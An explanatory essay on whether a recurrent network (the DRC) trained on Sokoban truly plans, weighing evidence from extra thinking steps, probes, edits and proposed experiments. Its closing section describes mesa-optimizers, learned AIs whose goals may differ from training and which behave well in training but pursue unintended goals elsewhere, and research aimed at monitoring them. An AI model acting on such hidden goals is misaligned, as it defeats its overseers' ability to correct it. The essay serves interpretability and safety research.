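In Sokoban, a similar experiment could test whether skipping ticks does more harm to the agent's current move or to the plan it carries into later moves. Two versions of the agent would each choose a move after the first of three ticks. One would run the other two ticks before the board changed, and the other would skip them. If only the version that skipped them played much worse, the main damage would come from its less developed plan.

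## Does a gain from extra steps show that a network plans?

By itself, a gain from extra steps is weak evidence of planning, because many computations that involve no planning also improve when they run longer. Better evidence that the DRC plans comes from its memory and weights. Researchers agree that its memory holds routes that guide its moves, but disagree about whether it compares alternative routes by their consequences, as stricter definitions of planning require.

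### The argument and its weak step

The inference from extra steps to planning runs as follows:

1. A network that plans does better with more computation on the same input.
2. This network does better with more computation on the same input.
3. Therefore, this network plans.

The third line doesn't follow from the first two, because networks that don't plan could also do better with more computation. For example, the prefix-sum networks solve longer strings when they iterate longer, but computing a running total doesn't involve choosing between actions.

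Guez and colleagues concluded from the waiting experiment only that the DRC was "exhibiting one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm". A network that does not plan could also have that property. The researchers used all three of their behavioural tests to argue that the DRC had learned an approximate form of planning.

A network that plans doesn't always gain from extra time. It may have already finished planning, or it may be unable to use more time. A ResNet can't benefit from extra time, but Bush and colleagues report evidence that one plans in Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in their ResNet. The absence of a gain is therefore weak evidence against planning.

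How much a gain should change our minds depends on how often networks that don't plan gain too. In terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(gain if it plans) / P(gain if it doesn't)

Suppose the odds that a network plans are even, and that a planner would gain from extra steps 90% of the time. Seeing a gain would raise the odds to only 3 to 2 if other recurrent networks would gain 60% of the time, but to 9 to 1 if they would gain 10% of the time. The prefix-sum results suggest that gains without planning aren't rare among networks that reuse a block.

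More specific results make it more likely that the agent plans. In the corridor levels, the agent needed a longer wait when the corridor was longer. Its decoded route changed during the wait, and edits to such routes changed what it did. These three results together would be hard to explain without a plan, but only the first comes from step counts alone.

### Three standards for planning

Guez and colleagues chose a behavioural standard because they didn't want to exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But simple procedures can also meet it. A program that fills dead ends solves loop-free mazes of any size, needs no training data, and finishes harder mazes when it gets more rounds. Experimenters can detect this shortcut by testing on mazes with loops, but they may not think to include them.

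A high score doesn't show that a network plans either, and a network with planning built into its design can still play badly. Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with three networks whose designs mirror planning methods. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of unfiltered Sokoban levels. A network that simulates the future with a learned model solved 84%, one that builds a tree of possible futures solved 57%, and one based on value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, solved 56%.

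Bush and colleagues look inside the network. By their standard, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. This resembles the usual definition for agents such as MuZero, a game-playing program that searches with a learned model of the game, but it lets the agent predict consequences by any method, with or without an explicit model.

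In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues separated having a plan from searching for one. A plan, on their definition, is a sequence of future actions. A network represents it causally if a simple model m can read it from the network's current state zₜ:

aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ)

Here sₖ is a board position that might occur later, and aₖ is the action the agent would take there. What m reads from zₜ must be accurate enough on average, and it must remain accurate when an experimenter edits zₜ, meaning that the agent then does what m reads from the edited state. The definition sets no threshold for accuracy. Edits to box directions worked about half the time, which Taufeeque and colleagues count as strong evidence.

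Search also requires the network to generate several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. The plans can be partial, and the evaluation can be a rough heuristic.

The table applies these standards to the DRC and to an idealized maze network that follows the dead-end rule exactly. The real network, DT-Net, follows the rule only approximately.

| Requirement | DRC(3,3) | Network that fills dead ends |
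|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a planner | Yes | Yes on loop-free mazes, no on mazes with loops |
| Forms plans | Yes | Yes, if a marked route counts as a plan |
| Evaluates plans by predicted consequences | Disputed | No |
| Acts on its plans | Yes | Not applicable, because it only outputs a route |
| Represents a plan causally | Yes, for box pushes | Untested |
| Searches | Disputed | No |

The rule for filling dead ends only counts a square's open neighbours. Filling a dead end rules out every route that enters the branch, which someone could call a kind of evaluation, but the rule never represents a route through the branch. It also cannot select the shorter of two routes that reach the goal.

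### Why researchers disagree about search

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs of search in the DRC and found none. In 2024 they concluded that it does not search, and marked this finding as low confidence.

One of these signs was a separate value for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on the DRC's memory to predict its estimate of future reward. Probes that used every square in a layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, depending on the layer, while probes that used a single square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network stored separate values for competing routes, the single-square readings might have shown them, but the researchers inspected the readings by eye and found no such pattern.

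A probe that used only the average of each channel over the board explained 95.2% to 99.5%. The researchers think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on. This count almost determines the value, because every move loses 0.1 points. The network's reward estimate may therefore summarize the plan it has already made without helping to choose it.

They also found that the time the network needed poorly matched the number of positions A* expanded, and saw no sign that the network held several plans at once. In one level, the probe first showed a box going down and to the right, and later a different route. The network may have considered two plans, or it may have had one plan and changed it.

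None of these failures rules out search. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the network could use a different heuristic from A*. It could also store how good a route is in some form other than expected reward, which their value probe would miss.

Bush and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, based on how plans change. They count it as evidence of evaluation when the network avoids or improves a bad plan. They also suggest that some mistakes in the decoded arrows are variations the network considers before reaching its final plan, since later moves almost always correct them.

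But a network can change a bad plan without evaluating it. Dead-end filling also narrows several routes to one without assessing any of them. Bush and colleagues describe a more persuasive case, in which the network drops a route that would block a corridor. A rule that only detects walls wouldn't detect this problem.

Bush and colleagues also found that the network still forms routes for the boxes on boards with no agent, which they take as a sign that its planning generalises. This result is harder to interpret, because a search that simulates legal moves from the current position couldn't start without an agent to move. The network evidently builds at least some box routes without working out how the agent would carry them out.

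In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found some of what the earlier study had missed, including competing routes held at once and a mechanism that selects between them. They list four things that a search algorithm needs, and argue that parts of the DRC correspond to them:

- a representation of states
- a transition model, which specifies where each action leads
- a heuristic for choosing what to explore next
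- a value function for choosing the final plan

The plan extension kernels supply part of a transition model. Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the strength of a route's activation to a Q function, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones. Both spread along the route, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation.

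They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Activation doesn't fall as a route gets longer, even though every step reduces the reward, and the suppression favours some directions over others. In the experiment where the network picked a 13-square route over a 7-square one, the extra pushes would have reduced the reward by 0.6 points, so a choice based on expected reward would have favoured the shorter route.

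By the 2024 definition, the DRC seems to generate competing partial plans and select one, at least for a single box. It is still uncertain whether it chooses that plan for its predicted outcome. To test this, researchers could record the strength of competing routes in thousands of levels and use an ordinary solver to calculate the best reward still possible after committing to each. If the network evaluates outcomes, the stronger route should usually allow the higher reward, even among routes that connect at the same tick and have equally long straight sections.

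### Could the memory just need filling?

Since the DRC begins each episode with an empty memory, waiting may help only by giving that memory time to reach its normal working state. If so, the gain would not be evidence of planning.

The corridor levels are better evidence against the warm-up explanation than the weak LSTM's result. A warm-up should take the same time regardless of corridor length, but longer corridors required longer waits.

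A 2025 experiment also suggests that the memory's contents matter. Each layer stores two sets of numbers, its cell state and its hidden state. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each with its average at the first tick of every environment step. Averaging the cell state lowered the solve rate by 21%, and averaging the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. Typical values therefore can't replace information about the level. But they replaced the states throughout the episode, and an average of many states may not resemble any real one, so the experiment doesn't isolate what happens at the start.

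A memory swap would be a more decisive test. The agent would wait six steps on one level, and the experimenter would then transfer its memory to a new level and let it move immediately. If the gain came from warming up, most of it should remain after the transfer. The first level should have walls but no boxes or targets, because routes remembered from it could mislead the agent on the new one.

### Could signals just need time to cross the board?

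Without extra steps before it moves, the agent might fail because information about a distant box hasn't reached the square where the network has to choose a push.

The results on corridor levels partly fit this explanation, but the agent had to wait longer than a signal would take to travel the same distance. On standard levels, a signal can cross the playing area in a single step, yet the solve rate peaks after six thinking steps.

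Travel time and planning are also compatible explanations, because a planner built from small filters has to move information across the board too. In the corridor levels, the information that travelled was the agent's walking route, which is part of a plan.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers could build levels in which every box is close to its target but the boxes have to move in a certain order. They could increase the number of pushes that depend on one another while keeping the distances fixed. If longer waits helped with the more complicated levels, travel time couldn't be the reason. They would also need a control in which the distances grow but there is only one route. The existing corridor levels can't separate the two because they vary only the distance.

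### Could waiting just prevent a hasty push?

On the levels the agent solved by waiting, its first three boxes reached their targets later, so it may benefit simply from not pushing too soon.

The board doesn't change during thinking steps, so any gain from them has to come from a change in the agent's memory. If an experimenter made the agent wait six steps and then restored its original memory, the agent would be in the same situation as if it hadn't waited, and its chance of solving the level would be the same.

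A more plausible version is that the network initially tends to push whatever box is nearby, and this tendency fades after a few ticks without a better plan replacing it. The corridor levels are evidence against this too. The agent faced the same tempting push in all of them, so if the tendency simply faded, it should have disappeared after the same wait in each.

Researchers could test this by letting the agent wait six steps and then erasing its 59 path channels just before it moves. Those channels would then be as empty as they are at the start of an ordinary episode, while the other 37 would keep their contents from the six steps. If the solve rate on medium levels fell from 81.3% to about 76.6%, the benefit would seem to come from the stored routes. If it stayed near 81.3%, something else would be responsible, such as a weaker tendency to push. The remaining channels might help the network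 rebuild its routes quickly, so the researchers should also decode the plan after the erasure to check for this.

### Could the network just be repeating local rules?

The network might apply simple rules to neighbouring squares until nothing changes. More steps would then bring it closer to a stable result. The plan extension kernels fit this description.

This doesn't rule out planning, since some planning algorithms are also local rules repeated until they settle. Value iteration is an example. It gives each state s a value V(s), the best total reward obtainable from there, and updates all the values together:

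Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γVₖ(s′)]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount on future rewards. For each available action, the rule adds the reward to the discounted value of s′, then keeps the largest total.

In an example maze, two routes lead from S to G, one through a and the other through b, c and d. If each move subtracts one point and there is no discount, the value of a square is minus its distance from G. The table shows these distances as value iteration computes them, starting with only G's distance known.

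| Round | G | a | S | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

From S, neighbour a has the shorter distance, so value iteration picks the short route. Every square in this maze has two open neighbours, so dead-end filling changes nothing and leaves both routes marked.

Both procedures use only neighbouring squares and can solve larger loop-free mazes with more steps, so their graphs of accuracy against the number of steps might look similar. Only value iteration calculates where actions lead and their costs, and this difference shows up in mazes with loops.

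The DRC lies somewhere between them. Its kernels contain some information about where pushes lead, but it has no record of route length, so it can't be running value iteration on the actual reward.

A similar objection is that extra steps only make the network deeper, so that it extracts more complicated features of the current board. But in a fully visible puzzle, a plan is itself a complicated feature of the board, so the question is which features the network extracts. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the current positions of the agent, boxes and other objects, and the correlation was below 20% for every channel. When they added the future moves of the agent and boxes, the correlation averaged 66.4% for the box-movement channels, so these channels evidently represent much more than the current layout.

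Pairs of nearly identical levels could show how far the network predicts consequences. One box would have the same open route to a target in both levels, but following it would seal off a second box in only one of them. A network that only checks for walls should treat the route the same way in both levels, while one that predicts consequences should drop it only where it seals off the second box. Researchers could then edit the first box's planned destination and see whether the second box's route changes too. Bush and colleagues found suggestive cases of this kind, but a large matched set would show whether they are typical.

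### What overthinking implies

When accuracy falls after many iterations, the network's update is unstable around the correct answer, meaning the network can reach that answer but doesn't reliably stay there.

If a network's answer gets worse with extra iterations, that doesn't show that the network wasn't planning earlier. What it does at iteration 100 can't change what it computed by iteration 30. For example, when the Tiny Recursive Model loses a correct Sudoku solution, that doesn't mean it found the solution by luck. Similarly, a network could build and compare routes for 30 iterations and then damage the result.

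A decline rules out some descriptions of what the network does, such as exact value iteration throughout the run. Once value iteration has reached the right values, further rounds leave them unchanged, so it wouldn't lose a correct answer. The network might still approximate value iteration for a while.

Stability isn't evidence of planning either, because dead-end filling also keeps its answer indefinitely. To find out whether a network planned before its accuracy fell, researchers would have to probe and edit its state at that earlier point, as was done with the DRC.

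### Mesa-optimization and the agent's goal

The Sokoban researchers also care whether the DRC plans because they want to study mesa-optimizers, which they describe as AIs that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. A mesa-optimizer's goals may differ from its training objective, and it may then behave well in training but pursue something unintended elsewhere. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues presented the DRC as a small network in which to study this problem. They hope that identifying a model's goal directly will make it possible to monitor and correct such failures.

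In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim the DRC shows that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. They base this on the network's internal planning process and on what they regard as a learned value function. This function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step, though they consider the difference harmless.

The claim depends on treating activation strength as a value, the same uncertain assumption behind the argument that the network searches. Leaving out the step penalty also may not give the agent a different goal. Shorter routes usually connect first and the agent takes them, so in most levels it still acts as though moves were penalized.

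Changing the number of steps can't show which goal an agent pursues. An agent could solve more levels after waiting whether it tries to finish the level, put as many boxes as possible on targets, or end the episode quickly. The solve rate measures only the outcome the experimenters chose, so an agent with some other goal might get better at pursuing it while solving fewer levels.

Researchers can tell goals apart only in situations where different goals lead to different actions. The test with the 13-square and 7-square routes was one such situation, and it depended on editing the network's starting memory. Mazes with loops are another. DT-Net doesn't reliably find the shortest path in them, which researchers couldn't have learned by running it longer on loop-free mazes.
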